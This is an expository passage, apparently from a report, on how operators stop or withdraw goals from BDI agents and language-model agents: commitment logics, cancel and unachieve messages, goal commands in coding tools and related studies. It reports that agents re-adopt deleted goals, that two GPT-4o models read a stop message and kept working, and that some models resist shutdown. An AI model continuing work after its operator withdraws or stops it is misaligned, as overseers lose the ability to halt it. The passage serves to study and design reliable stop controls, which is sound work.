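If the operator deletes only some intentions, the rest may no longer fit together, because some of them may have relied on a deleted one. Research on intention revision has found that there is often more than one reasonable way for an agent to repair its intentions after a change.

Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues (2012), in *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents*, use the example of an agent that intends to buy a laptop and a printer on a budget of $1,700. It has chosen a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and the printer will cost between $300 and $500. To turn this into a case of deletion, suppose that the agent also intended to sell an old computer for $500, which would have raised its budget to $2,200. It could then have afforded both purchases whatever the prices turned out to be. Now the operator deletes the sale. The agent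 can repair its remaining intentions in several ways:

- It can keep the laptop and drop the printer.
- It can keep the printer and drop the laptop.
- It can keep both and choose a cheaper laptop. A Lenovo costs at most $1,000, and a laptop bought online costs at most $800.

Shapiro and colleagues compare the repairs by three principles. The agent should prefer intentions that can succeed in a wider range of circumstances, keep as many of its top-level goals as possible, and change its chosen means as little as possible. If the agent can only drop intentions, the first two options tie, since each keeps one purchase that is certain to be affordable. Shapiro and colleagues prefer the third option because it keeps both goals. The Lenovo seems preferable to the online purchase under the last principle, since the agent would still be buying in a shop.

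The operator may have a strong view about whether the laptop or the printer matters more. None of the three principles accounts for that view, and deleting the sale does not communicate it.

The same framework gives a standard for judging an order to clear everything. An empty set of intentions succeeds in all circumstances because it contains nothing to carry out, so by the first principle alone, an agent would always do best to give up everything. Shapiro and colleagues therefore exclude the empty set from that comparison, and show that their agent drops all its intentions only when no selection of them has any chance of success. Clearing everything is thus almost always excessive as a way of repairing a conflict, but an operator in an emergency has a different purpose and may reasonably accept the loss.

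Grant and colleagues add a requirement that the intentions be the best available. Under their definition, which Leask adopts in *GROVE*, a rational agent must also have a consistent picture of its surroundings and intentions that fit that picture and each other. Leask's model, also called GROVE, starts from the agent's goal–plan trees. It works out the possible orders for the steps in all the agent's plans, discards those the agent could not execute, and ranks the rest by preference. The agent then commits to the highest-ranked order. A more practical version examines only a sample of the possible orders. Such an agent could choose between the laptop and the printer, but it would use the preferences in its program, which might differ from the operator's.

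An agent whose intentions must be optimal may undo a stop command. In Leask's account, revising intentions includes adding them as well as dropping or changing them. Suppose an operator deletes an intention but leaves the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences alone. If the intention belonged to the best set before, it still does, so an agent that seeks the best set has reason to adopt it again. This more sophisticated agent would restore the intention by comparing its options, whereas the cleaning robot restores its goal by simply checking whether the goal is missing.

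Deleting an intention can also make some of the agent's beliefs wrong. Shoham's "database perspective" on intention revision, developed by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham and later by van Zee and colleagues, treats the agent's beliefs and intentions as a database that must remain consistent after every change. The purchasing agent may have recorded that it will have $2,200 to spend, a belief that was reasonable only because it intended to sell the old computer. Jason's drop commands don't change any beliefs, so if the operator cleared every intention and a user then asked again for a laptop and a printer, the agent could commit to purchases it cannot pay for.

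### Narrower remedies

The alternatives to clearing everything can stop the current work, prevent the goal from returning, or do both. The comparison below applies them to the cleaning robot in CANPLAN2, adding commands where the language lacks them.

| Remedy | Effect on the current cleaning | Whether the rule restores the goal | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all intentions | Stops without clean-up | Yes, in the next cycle | All stop |
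| Abort the cleaning goal's tree | Stops after clean-up | Yes, once the agent has dropped the goal | None |
| Suspend the cleaning goal | Pauses | No, as long as the suspended goal stays in the intention base | None |
| Switch off the rule | Continues | No | None |
| Switch off the rule, then abort the tree | Stops after clean-up | No | None |
| Halt the interpreter | Stops, except for any action already under way | Not until someone restarts the agent | All stop |

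Suspending the goal works better here than deleting it, because a suspended goal that remains in the intention base still counts as present, so the agent does not add another. CANPLAN2 does not support suspension. If a designer added it by moving suspended goals to a separate list, the third condition would become true and the agent would add a new copy of the goal. PRS keeps suspended intentions in the intention structure, which is safer for this purpose.

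**Switching off the rule** deals with the cause. A programmer could write it with an extra condition:

RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy ∧ ¬Stopped ⇝ Goal(¬RoomDirty, clean, HasWork)

The operator's order then reaches the agent as the belief "stopped". That belief does not affect a goal the robot already has, so the operator must also abort the current cleaning. The belief can arrive in the first cycle after the deletion and still block the rule, because a CANPLAN2 agent takes in new beliefs before it updates its goals. Putting the operator's wish in the goal's failure condition instead would stop work on the goal, but the rule does not check that condition and could keep adding the goal back.

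In Jason, the corresponding step is to remove the plan that sets the goal, using `.remove_plan`. The museum robot would then no longer patrol at nightfall. But the change may not last. Williams points out that Jason agents can send each other plans as well as goals and beliefs, so another agent could restore the plan.

Both methods cover only the rule or plan the operator knows about, so a user's request or a subgoal in another plan can still lead the robot to clean. A programmer could block cleaning more centrally in PRS, where metalevel plans can determine which of the triggered plans the system adopts. One such plan could reject every plan for cleaning, whatever triggered it. The operator would still have to specify which plans count as cleaning, and each copy of PRS would need the same metalevel plan.

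**Aborting one goal–plan tree** stops the goal the operator wants dropped and leaves the others running. The robot returns the vacuum cleaner to its cupboard and goes on charging its battery. This is enough if the goal came from a single request that nobody is likely to repeat. If a rule or a maintenance goal produced it, the operator needs to disable that source before aborting the tree.

Halting the interpreter prevents the agent from re-adopting a dropped goal by any route inside the agent, because the cycle that applies its rules no longer runs. In Jason, `.kill_agent` removes one agent and `.stopMAS` stops all the agents in the system. The Java code for the agents' environment can also remove an agent or halt the system. Unlike an order to drop a goal, an order from this code does not have to wait its turn among the agent's events.

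Halting has all the drawbacks of clearing everything, and some of its own. An action already under way may continue after the reasoning stops. A robot halted in the middle of a corridor has no plan left for moving out of the way or charging its battery. Removing one agent does not stop any agents it delegated work to. Even stopping all of them does not affect programs outside the system, such as the one run by the company that has already accepted Alice's flight booking.

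The goal may also return when someone restarts the agent. Jason's `.save_agent` command stores an agent's beliefs and plans in a file. An agent that starts from this file has none of its old intentions, but it has the beliefs and plans that produced them. If the cleaning robot were saved and restarted this way, with its motivation library intact and the room still dirty, it would adopt the cleaning goal again in its first cycle.

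## Making the commitment depend on the operator's wish

Deleting a goal does not change the agent's reasons for having it, so a deleted goal can return. A designer can instead make the operator's wish one of those reasons, so that the agent is committed to the goal only while the operator wants it. If the operator then says "I no longer want you to go home", the agent updates its belief about what the operator wants and drops the goal under its own rules. The best-known commitment strategies include no condition about anyone's wishes, so an agent that follows one of them can believe the message and still keep going home.

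### Rules for giving up a goal

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies in a logic that treats the future as a branching tree. Something is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch and *optional* if it holds on at least one. The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". BEL, GOAL and INTEND stand for what the agent believes, has as a goal, and intends. With I(g) as shorthand for INTEND(inevitable ◇g), the intention that g will eventually come about on every branch, the strategies are:

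- *Blind commitment:* I(g) → inevitable [I(g) U BEL(g)]. The agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved g.
- *Single-minded commitment:* I(g) → inevitable [I(g) U (BEL(g) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇g))]. The agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved g, or no longer believes that g is possible.
- *Open-minded commitment:* I(g) → inevitable [I(g) U (BEL(g) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇g))]. The agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has achieved g, or no longer has g as a goal.

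These formulas determine how long the agent must keep an intention, but other axioms can require it to drop one. An agent can intend something only if it has it as a goal, and can have it as a goal only if it believes it is possible. A single-minded agent that stops believing g is possible must therefore stop intending it.

A blindly committed agent must keep its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and under the same axioms it can keep the intention only while it believes success is possible. It can therefore never find out that g cannot be achieved. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent will come to believe, on every branch, that it has achieved g. In their model, no order from an operator can prevent this.

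Rao and Georgeff prove the same result for a single-minded agent only with the extra premise that the agent keeps believing g is possible until it believes it has achieved g. They see this premise as a limitation of the theorem, because the agent cannot ensure that it holds. But an operator can stop the agent before it believes it has achieved g only if the premise fails and the agent stops believing g is possible.

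In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined a persistent goal for an agent x and a state p. The definition has three clauses:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

- GOAL(x, LATER p): x has the goal that p, which is false now, will be true at some later time.
- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is false now.
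- BEFORE(…): before x gives up the goal, x must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. (The symbol □ means "always".)

The relativised version adds a condition q, and one more way out in the third clause:

P-R-GOAL(x, p, q) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

The agent can now also give up the goal once it believes q is false. The definition does not specify q, so a designer can set it to "the operator wants p".

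### One message, four agents

Suppose the agent is walking to the station when its operator says, "I no longer want you to go home." The message is sincere and the agent believes it.

A blindly committed agent keeps walking because its rule refers only to whether it is home. A single-minded agent would also stop if it believed it could not get home, but it learns from the message only what the operator wants. The trains are still running and it can still get home, so it keeps walking too.

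An open-minded agent stops if "go home" is no longer among its goals. Rao and Georgeff do not specify what removes a goal, so the effect of the message depends on some other part of the program. Sardina and Padgham say an open-minded agent would drop a goal if the motivation for it were no longer valid. On that reading, the agent stops if it was going home because the operator wanted it to, but carries on if it was going home to charge its battery.

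If the agent's commitment is relativised to q, "the operator wants me to go home", the agent now believes that q is false. The definition then no longer requires it to keep the goal, but doesn't require it to drop the goal either. In Cohen and Levesque's logic an agent's goals must be compatible with its beliefs, so an agent that believes it is home, or that it will never get there, cannot still have the goal of getting there later. Believing that q is false creates no such conflict, because an agent can consistently have a goal that its operator doesn't share. The designer therefore has to add a rule that the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes q is false.

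| Commitment to "go home" | Effect of the operator's message | What else would end the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | Believing that it is home |
| Single-minded | None | Believing that it is home, or no longer believing that it can get there |
| Open-minded | The agent stops if another rule removes the goal | Believing that it is home, or losing the goal for some other reason |
| Relativised to the operator's wish | The agent is free to stop, and does so if the designer has added that rule | Believing that it is home, or that it will never get there |

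An operator who wants to stop a single-minded agent has few options. One is to make the goal impossible. If the goal is to get home, this means closing off the train, the bicycle, the bus and any other route the agent knows about. Another is to deceive the agent by telling it that every route is closed or that it is already home. The agent may then use that false belief in other plans. For example, if it thinks all the roads are closed, it might also cancel a delivery.

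The operator may be able to stop the agent honestly, because Rao and Georgeff's condition for dropping a goal is weaker than a belief that g is impossible. In their logic, an agent believes something only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. If a storm really might close every route, a truthful warning could be enough to make the agent stop believing that g is achievable and drop the goal. The same warning would not release an agent with a persistent goal, which must believe that it will never get home. In either case, the operator can use a truthful warning only if the weather supports it.

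An agent can also stay committed to a means after dropping the end it serves. Rao and Georgeff suggest a mixed strategy in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen. Such an agent might give up the goal of going home but remain committed to catching the train, since catching it is still possible. A designer can avoid this by relativising each subgoal to the goal above it. For "catch the train", q would be "I still have the goal of going home", so giving up that goal would also release the agent from its commitment to catching the train.

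### Withdrawal as a failure condition

In CANPLAN2, a programmer can get much the same effect from a goal's failure condition. Sardina and Padgham intend this condition to cover goals that are "not required anymore" as well as impossible ones. For the journey, the programmer could write:

Goal(at home, go home, withdrawn)

The operator's message reaches the agent as the belief "withdrawn". If it arrives during the walk to the station, the rules work as follows:

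1. The agent finishes the walk, which counts as a single step.
2. It takes in new events, including the belief "withdrawn".
3. It updates its goals. Since it now believes the failure condition, it replaces the whole goal, including the train plan and the plans held in reserve, with a test that always fails.
4. In a later cycle, it removes what is left of the intention.

The agent takes no further action towards home after step 2. The restart rule does not apply once the agent believes the failure condition. But it also does no clean-up. Sardina and Padgham expect that the separate work on aborting plans could be combined with their language, and abort-methods would fill this gap.

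If someone again asks the agent to go home while it still believes "withdrawn", the result depends on which event represents the request. In CANPLAN2, a request from outside is a plain event with no failure condition. If that event is "go home" itself, the agent picks a plan and sets off. The programmer can prevent this by using a separate event for requests, such as "asked to go home", with a plan that contains the full declarative goal. The agent cannot adopt a declarative goal while it believes the failure condition, so the goal fails before the agent acts on it. Each copy of the goal that a motivation rule posts fails in the same way.

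This protection can last too long. Suppose the operator withdraws the goal on Monday, then on Tuesday asks the agent to go home. If nobody has deleted the belief "withdrawn", Tuesday's goal fails at once. The programmer could number the requests and use a failure condition such as "request 17 withdrawn", so that withdrawing one request does not affect the next.

An agent can still reroute after the operator withdraws a subgoal this way. In the soda example, if the operator withdraws only the goal of buying soda, the agent falls back on its plan to buy water. If it has no other plan and "quench thirst" is itself a declarative goal, the agent restarts the soda plan. It may walk to the shop again before it reaches the withdrawn subgoal and fails again.

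Putting the condition on the higher goal avoids both outcomes. If the failure condition for "quench thirst" is "the operator no longer wants me to get a drink", the agent drops that goal and everything beneath it once it believes the condition is true. The higher goal has to be declarative because a plain event has no failure condition.

### Cancelling a request

When operator and agent are separate programs, or the operator works through one, the withdrawal has to travel as a message. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry body, published a standard set of message types for this kind of communication. The standard, FIPA (2002), includes one called *cancel*, with this definition for a sender i, a receiver j and an action a:

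⟨i, cancel(j, a)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, disconfirm(j, Iᵢ Done(a))⟩

Iᵢ Done(a) means that i intends j to have done a. To "disconfirm" a statement is to tell the receiver that it is false. The sender must have dropped the intention and must believe that the receiver thinks the intention still exists, or at least might. The sender's aim is for the receiver to believe that the sender has no such intention.

That belief, BEL(x, ¬q), releases an agent whose commitment is relativised to the sender's intention. The message supplies the belief, and the agent's own rule then makes it drop the commitment. A single-minded agent could accept the same message, update its beliefs correctly, and still pursue the goal.

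In FIPA, *cancel* withdraws a request without implying that the sender wants the action not to happen, and without asking the receiver to stop. A sender who wants the receiver to stop should send a separate request, which the receiver is free to ignore.

The difference matters when the agent has more than one reason for a goal. Suppose it was going home both because its operator asked and because its charger is there. A *cancel* removes only the first reason, so the agent may still go home even though it understood the command. An operator who wants it to stay has to ask for that.

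The standard is less strict about standing requests. In its example, one agent asks another to report a widget's price whenever it is above 50, then cancels the request. FIPA recommends *cancel* for ending the entire effect of such a request, but concedes that the formal definition may not properly capture this use. A designer therefore can't assume that every *cancel* only reports the sender's intentions.

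An operator also cannot assume that the agent will recognise the message, because an agent can comply with the standard while implementing only the message type for replying that it has not understood.

### Unachieve, and whose request it is

In AgentSpeak, a sender can use an *achieve* message to ask an agent to take on a goal and an *unachieve* message to ask it to drop one (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007, *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*). Before acting on either, the receiving agent applies a test called SocAcc ("socially acceptable"), which the designer writes. The test takes the sender, the type of message and its content as inputs. If a message fails the test, the agent discards it without replying.

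If the agent accepts an *unachieve* message for "go home", it adds the goal-deletion event −!go_home to its queue. The rule doesn't remove any intention. Vieira and colleagues assume that the agent has a plan for the event that handles everything involved in dropping the goal. They note that the plan may need special mechanisms for changing the agent's intentions, which Jason provides but their semantics leaves out.

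Jason uses the same event for failed plans, and the overlap can be harmful. Suppose the program contains the backtracking line from Hübner and colleagues, which sets the goal "go home" again after a failure. Under the published rule, an *unachieve* message also triggers this line. Nothing has removed the original intention to go home, so the journey continues and the request to stop gives the agent a second intention to go home.

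The rule also doesn't check whether the sender of an *unachieve* message made the original request. It could hardly do so, because the event for a new goal doesn't record who asked for it. If Alice and her colleague Bob have both asked the agent to go home, and SocAcc accepts messages from both, Bob's *unachieve* applies to the whole goal, not just to his own request.

Vieira and colleagues treat beliefs differently. When Bob tells the agent something, the agent records him as a source of that belief. If he later sends an *untell* message, the agent removes him from the list of sources, and it deletes the belief only if there was no other source. A programmer can use this machinery to keep track of wishes. Alice and Bob each tell the agent `wanted(go_home)`, and the program includes this plan:

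`-wanted(go_home) : not wanted(go_home) <- .drop_desire(go_home).`

When Bob takes back his request, the agent checks whether anyone else still wants it to go home. If Alice does, the context condition is false and the journey continues. When Alice withdraws too, the agent drops the goal. The condition is needed because the agent gets a deletion event each time a source withdraws, even if the belief survives. Without it, Bob's withdrawal would end the journey even though Alice still wanted it.

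The plan responds to a change, so it does not affect a goal that the agent adopts after the last request is gone. The plans for "go home" therefore also need `wanted(go_home)` in their context conditions.

### Commitments to another agent

Research on social commitments explicitly represents who asked for what. In *Implementing Commitment-Based Interactions*, Winikoff writes C(A, B, p) for a debtor A's commitment to a creditor B to bring about p. A conditional commitment, CC(A, B, q, p), turns into C(A, B, p) when q becomes true. In the main example, an online trade, the customer promises to pay once the goods arrive, and the merchant promises a receipt once the customer has paid.

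A social commitment ends when its condition comes true. Models in the literature also commonly let the creditor *release* the debtor and the debtor *cancel* the commitment. The difference matters for a stop command. If the agent is the debtor and the operator is the creditor, only the operator can release the agent, but cancellation would let the agent abandon a task the operator still wants. Each commitment also has a specific creditor, so Bob cannot release the agent from a promise to Alice.

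Winikoff translates commitments into BDI programs by storing them as beliefs and turning each permitted action into a pair of plans, one for the agent that performs it and one for the agent that receives the message. The actions can delete facts as well as add them, so a designer could define a release like this:

- The operator's plan deletes C(agent, operator, at home) from the operator's own beliefs and sends the message "release".
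- The agent's plan responds to "release" by deleting the same commitment from the agent's beliefs.

An agent may still have a goal after its promise to pursue it is cancelled. The promise is a social commitment, which is a relation between two parties, while the commitments of Rao and Georgeff concern how firmly one agent keeps its own intentions. To connect the promise to the goal, the designer can make the absence of the promise a failure condition of the goal, or use the promise as q, the condition on which the goal depends.

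A release can also be too narrow. Suppose the agent has promised to go home now and has separately promised to go home whenever the cat needs feeding. Releasing it from the first promise leaves the second in place, so when the cat needs feeding, the agent has a new commitment to go home.

In the simplest version of Winikoff's translation, the two agents take turns, and after sending a message each does nothing further in the interaction until the other replies. An operator who needed to interrupt could therefore release the agent only on the operator's turn. Winikoff then relaxes this assumption, which introduces race conditions. For example, a release might cross with a message from the agent reporting that it is already home.

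### Noticing the withdrawal in time

In all these designs, the agent has to receive the operator's message, believe it, and then act on the new belief, and any of these steps can fail.

The operator's message withdrawing the wish may never arrive. Vieira and colleagues expect failures to be common in multi-agent systems, where a machine or network may crash. Even a delivered message may have to wait, because the agent processes one message at the start of each reasoning cycle, in an order the programmer sets. The programmer should therefore give a withdrawal priority over routine messages.

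The form of the condition determines what the agent does when a message is lost. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent remains committed until it believes that q is false, so it keeps the goal if the operator's stop message never arrives. A designer could instead let the agent keep the goal only while it has a recent confirmation, perhaps from the last ten minutes, that the operator wants it. The agent would then stop if messages were lost, but network faults would also interrupt work that the operator wanted done. Those interruptions are probably worth accepting for a robot carrying something dangerous.

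An agent may also have the right belief but not act on it for some time. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* describes a typical control loop in which the agent takes in new information, updates its beliefs, and then decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it decides not to, it carries out the next action of its current plan. A *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity, while a *bold* agent reconsiders only after carrying out the whole plan.

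Suppose a bold agent has just reached the station, with three steps of its train plan remaining, when it learns that its operator no longer wants it to go home. The agent updates its belief immediately but doesn't reconsider its intentions until it has arrived home.

Making every agent cautious would leave less time for acting, because cautious agents deliberate more often. In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in simulated environments. Bold agents did better when the environment changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed quickly. Schut and Wooldridge let the agent choose whether to deliberate as it runs. The agent estimates how much deliberation would improve its next action, subtracts what it would lose by delaying, and deliberates if the result is positive. In their tests, this agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy.

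Neither approach is a good way to decide when an agent should check whether its operator has withdrawn a goal. The experiments measured how well agents achieved their own goals, so an agent that gives up a goal at its operator's request may score worse. An agent that weighs the value of deliberation also has no reason to consider the operator's change of mind unless its designer has included it in the utilities.

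Checking for a withdrawal doesn't require deliberation. In CANPLAN2, the agent compares each active goal's failure condition with its beliefs at the end of every cycle, and if "withdrawn" is a simple belief, the check is little more than a lookup. Even a bold agent, which rarely reconsiders its plans, can therefore check every cycle whether the operator has withdrawn the goal.

Robots add another delay, because separate programs often handle reasoning and movement. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues combined a BDI deliberator with a navigation system for Milou, a robot that carries potato crisps from two rooms in a food factory to a laboratory for testing. The deliberator runs once every two seconds and the navigation system every 100 milliseconds, so the navigation system can run about 20 times before the deliberator next considers the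 robot's intentions.

In a simulated run, the robot Milou found the door to room A closed after about 20 seconds. The navigation system still had the goal of reaching room A, so it planned a route to another door through a cluttered corridor, and the robot set off. Only at about 30 seconds did the deliberator replace that goal with one of going to room B.

The deliberator detected the problem because the navigation system continually reports how far the robot has satisfied its current goal and how adequate its current plan is, each as a number between 0 and 1. The closed door reduced the plan's adequacy to 0, and the detour raised it only to 0.2. Parsons and colleagues list a fall in adequacy and a rise in satisfaction as two possible triggers for reconsidering. An operator's withdrawal would cause neither, since the door would still be open and the plan as good as before, so the design would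 need a separate trigger for withdrawals.

The robot would also need a way to tell its navigation system that the operator has withdrawn the goal. Parsons and colleagues assume that an agent can change its intentions only through explicit deliberation, and they divide the robot's beliefs between the deliberator and the navigation system. If the withdrawal reaches only the deliberator, the navigation system keeps driving the robot towards the old destination until the deliberator sends it a different instruction.

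### Choosing the condition and protecting it

An agent can learn of the operator's change of mind at once and still carry on if the designer has chosen the wrong q. Here are four conditions that look similar, and what each one does when the operator says, "I no longer want you to go home":

| Condition q | Result |
|---|---|
| The operator asked me to go home | The agent continues, because the operator did ask, and nothing can change that |
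| The operator wants the cat fed | The agent continues if the operator still wants the cat fed |
| Somebody wants me to go home | The agent continues if anyone else does |
| The operator wants me to go home | The agent is free to stop |

With the second condition, the agent can turn round if a neighbour feeds the cat, without waiting for an instruction, which the fourth condition would not allow. But the second condition relies on the designer to guess correctly why the operator wanted the journey. An agent could use both conditions and give up the goal when either becomes false.

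The plan for Alice and Bob implements the third condition, which suits two colleagues with an equal claim on the agent's time. It is unsuitable for a safety stop, because one person with a good reason to halt the agent should not have to persuade everyone else to withdraw their requests. A designer can handle that case with a separate failure condition, such as "an authorised person has objected", which a single message can make true.

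If a message can release the agent from its goals, someone may forge such a message. In the formal semantics of Vieira and colleagues, the communication system fills in the sender's name when it delivers a message, so an agent cannot pose as another. A real network may not guarantee this, depending on how it authenticates senders. The agent's own tests can't detect a forged name, because SocAcc takes the sender's name as given.

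If the agent accepts a forged withdrawal, it abandons work that somebody wanted, and an attacker could keep it idle by sending such messages repeatedly. If it rejects a genuine withdrawal, it carries on against its operator's wishes. Since SocAcc takes the type of message into account, a designer can set different standards for starting and stopping, for instance by letting only Alice give the agent goals but letting anyone in the building withdraw them. This arrangement is sensible for a cleaning robot, but much less so for an agent that monitors the pressure in a fuel tank.

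## Whether the distinction holds for agents built on language models

All the stop commands described so far change a record that a BDI program keeps. An agent built on a language model may have no separate record of its goal. The model generates text from its context, which is the text it is given, usually including the conversation so far. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out any tool calls in the output, such as an instruction to run a command or send an email, then adds the results to the context and runs the model again. An agent may pursue a goal through hundreds of these steps only because the request is still in the context.

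Stopping a plan is still different from withdrawing a goal in an agent built on a language model. But the goal may be in several places at once, and the usual stop controls affect few of them.

### Where the goal is

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps the BDI terms onto these systems. Goals come from users, alerts or policies, and intentions take the form of structured plans, queued tool calls or workflows. Suppose Alice's assistant is a language-model agent and she has asked it to submit her paper. After an hour's work, the goal may exist in five forms:

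- her request in the conversation
- a task list that the model wrote for itself, with entries such as "get clearance"
- a note in saved memory, which the agent consults in later sessions
- a persistent goal setting, which makes the harness run the model again if it stops before the work is done
- the instructions that the model gave to a sub-agent, a second run of a model with its own context.

Sub-agents are common. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handed at least one task to a sub-agent in 48% of its sessions in the dataset.

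The closest thing to a plan is the current series of tool calls, perhaps with the task list, but commitment is harder to find. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, rate how fully modern systems reproduce older mechanisms, on a scale from 0 to 4. A stored intention gets only a 2 if changing it doesn't automatically change what the agent does. They reviewed eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems, and none combined a persistent intention, rules for reconsidering it, and control over the method in use. In many agents, the only commitment is probably the model's tendency to keep following the instructions in its context.

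Now Alice wants the assistant to stop. In a typical design, her options have these effects:

| Where the goal is | Interrupt key | Cancelled tool call | "Stop" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the conversation | Stays | Stays | Stays, with a later message that contradicts it |
| Task list | Stays | Stays | Stays unless the model edits the list |
| Saved memory | Stays | Stays | Stays unless the model edits the note |
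| Persistent goal setting | Depends on the product | Stays | Stays unless the message is the command for clearing it |
| Sub-agent's instructions | Depends on whether the harness also stops sub-agents | Stay, unless that call was running the sub-agent | Stay unless the model or harness passes the message on |

Leaving the request in place probably suits most people who press the interrupt key. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The most common kind of user corrected the agent's work in detail but kept the same goal throughout. Users who changed their goal partway through accounted for at most 8% of sessions, based on a language model's classification.

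The BDI agent that walked from the station to the bus stop had no record of who had stopped its first plan or why. A language-model agent has one advantage over it, because a harness can write the reason into the context. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that turns each denied or cancelled call into a message telling the model not to attempt the denied action by other means. If the model follows that instruction, one cancellation can rule out routes that nobody listed in advance. But the agent still has the goal, and the harness relies on the model to work out which other actions amount to the denied one.

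### When a user takes back part of a request

When a user withdraws something in conversation, the model's context contains both the request and the withdrawal. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well six models handle this on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or planning a route. In the retraction version, the first request includes an extra requirement, and a later message withdraws it. That message arrives at 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run.

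With the message withdrawing a requirement, the models completed from 19% (Mistral Large 3) to 52% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the tasks. Without it, they completed 13% to 30%, scored against the same final request. So the retraction often had the intended effect. The remaining failures are hard to interpret because no agent received the final request from the start. Some may have occurred because the agent kept the withdrawn requirement, and others because the websites were difficult.

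One of their examples shows that an old instruction can also persist in an agent's environment, even after the agent accepts a change. An agent was comparing travel times to a university when its user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the route planner's form, so the agent answered for the wrong journey. Similarly, GOAL's shopping agent could drop a book from its goals and leave it in the cart.

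Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested eight models on 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries and similar fields. In one condition, the model received the final task in a single message. In the others, a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements over a conversation, then asked for the answer. The models got between 58% and 64% of the tasks fully right from a single message, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes.

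The length of the conversation explains little of the drop in score. The average was 0.778 out of 1 for a single message, 0.734 for control conversations with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.469 for the matching conversations with changes.

The transcripts suggest that much of the loss may come from confusion about the current request rather than from withdrawn goals surviving in these models. Zhang and colleagues report that agents often left a deleted requirement out of the answer, as they should. In tasks that involved calling a function, a common error was to put the new value in the wrong slot after a replacement.

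Both studies also leave the main question open, because the user never withdraws the whole request and the agent still has a task to finish after the last message. A model could do well on either test and still carry on after a user says "forget it, I don't need this any more".

A small test in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) comes closer, because its message told the agent to stop altogether. When the message appeared in the conversation, two GPT-4o models mentioned it in all 20 trials and stopped in none. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the message appeared in a command's output. The GPT-4o models had evidently read the message, so a lost or late instruction can't explain why they continued. All three models are old, and the rates may be a poor guide to current ones. Other researchers have found that some models resist shutdown when they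 have a task to finish.

### Separate commands for the turn and the goal

Some coding agents now store the goal as a separate record and have commands for removing it. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a goal that belongs to one conversation thread. When the thread is idle and the goal is active and within its budget, Codex can start another turn without a prompt.

Interrupting Codex pauses the goal, and resuming the thread can restore it. In BDI terms, the interrupt suspends the goal, while `/goal clear` withdraws it. The model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause or clear it.

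This division matters if Alice types "please stop working on this" as an ordinary message. The model can reply, but it cannot clear the goal. Under the published rules, the thread is then idle with an active goal, so Codex may start another turn. Alice's message may still stop the work in practice, but only if the model makes no tool call in that turn, in which case Codex suppresses the next one.

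Claude Code has a similar feature. According to Anthropic, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and gives one of three verdicts on the goal:

1. If the goal is not yet met, Claude starts another turn.
2. If it is met, Claude Code clears it.
3. If it is impossible, Claude Code clears it too.

The last two verdicts are the conditions under which Cohen and Levesque's agent may give up a persistent goal. None of the three verdicts means that the user no longer wants the result. The user withdraws the goal with a separate command, `/goal clear`, or its alias `/goal stop`. The documentation does not list an ordinary message saying "stop" among the things that clear a goal, nor does it list the Esc key, which Anthropic describes as a way to interrupt a response and type again.

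Closing the program does not withdraw the goal either. When the user resumes a session, Claude Code restores any goal that was active when the session ended, but not one the user had cleared. It can also start work from an idle screen. If a sub-agent or background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones checking the goal and starts a new turn when the result arrives.

Other designers have chosen differently. According to Command Code's *Work Towards an Objective With /goal*, Ctrl+C interrupts the agent and clears the goal, while `/goal clear` removes the goal but lets the current step finish. A user who switches products could easily mistake what each one does.

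Codex keeps the goal after an interruption because its designers intended it to. These descriptions cover how the products should behave, and bugs could make them behave differently.

### Work that continues after a stop

An agent sometimes carries on for reasons unrelated to its goal. *Nexus* (2026) reports an experiment with a twelve-stage task in which each stage added a line to a record. The experimenters cancelled the task after the third stage. A program that checked for cancellation before each stage stopped there, while one that never checked added the other nine lines. The second program was only running to its end, like a BDI agent finishing an action it has started, though an observer might think it had ignored the order or found a way round it.

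*Airlock* (2026) compares what stop commands can stop under common standards and frameworks. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has a command to cancel one task but none to cancel all tasks. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

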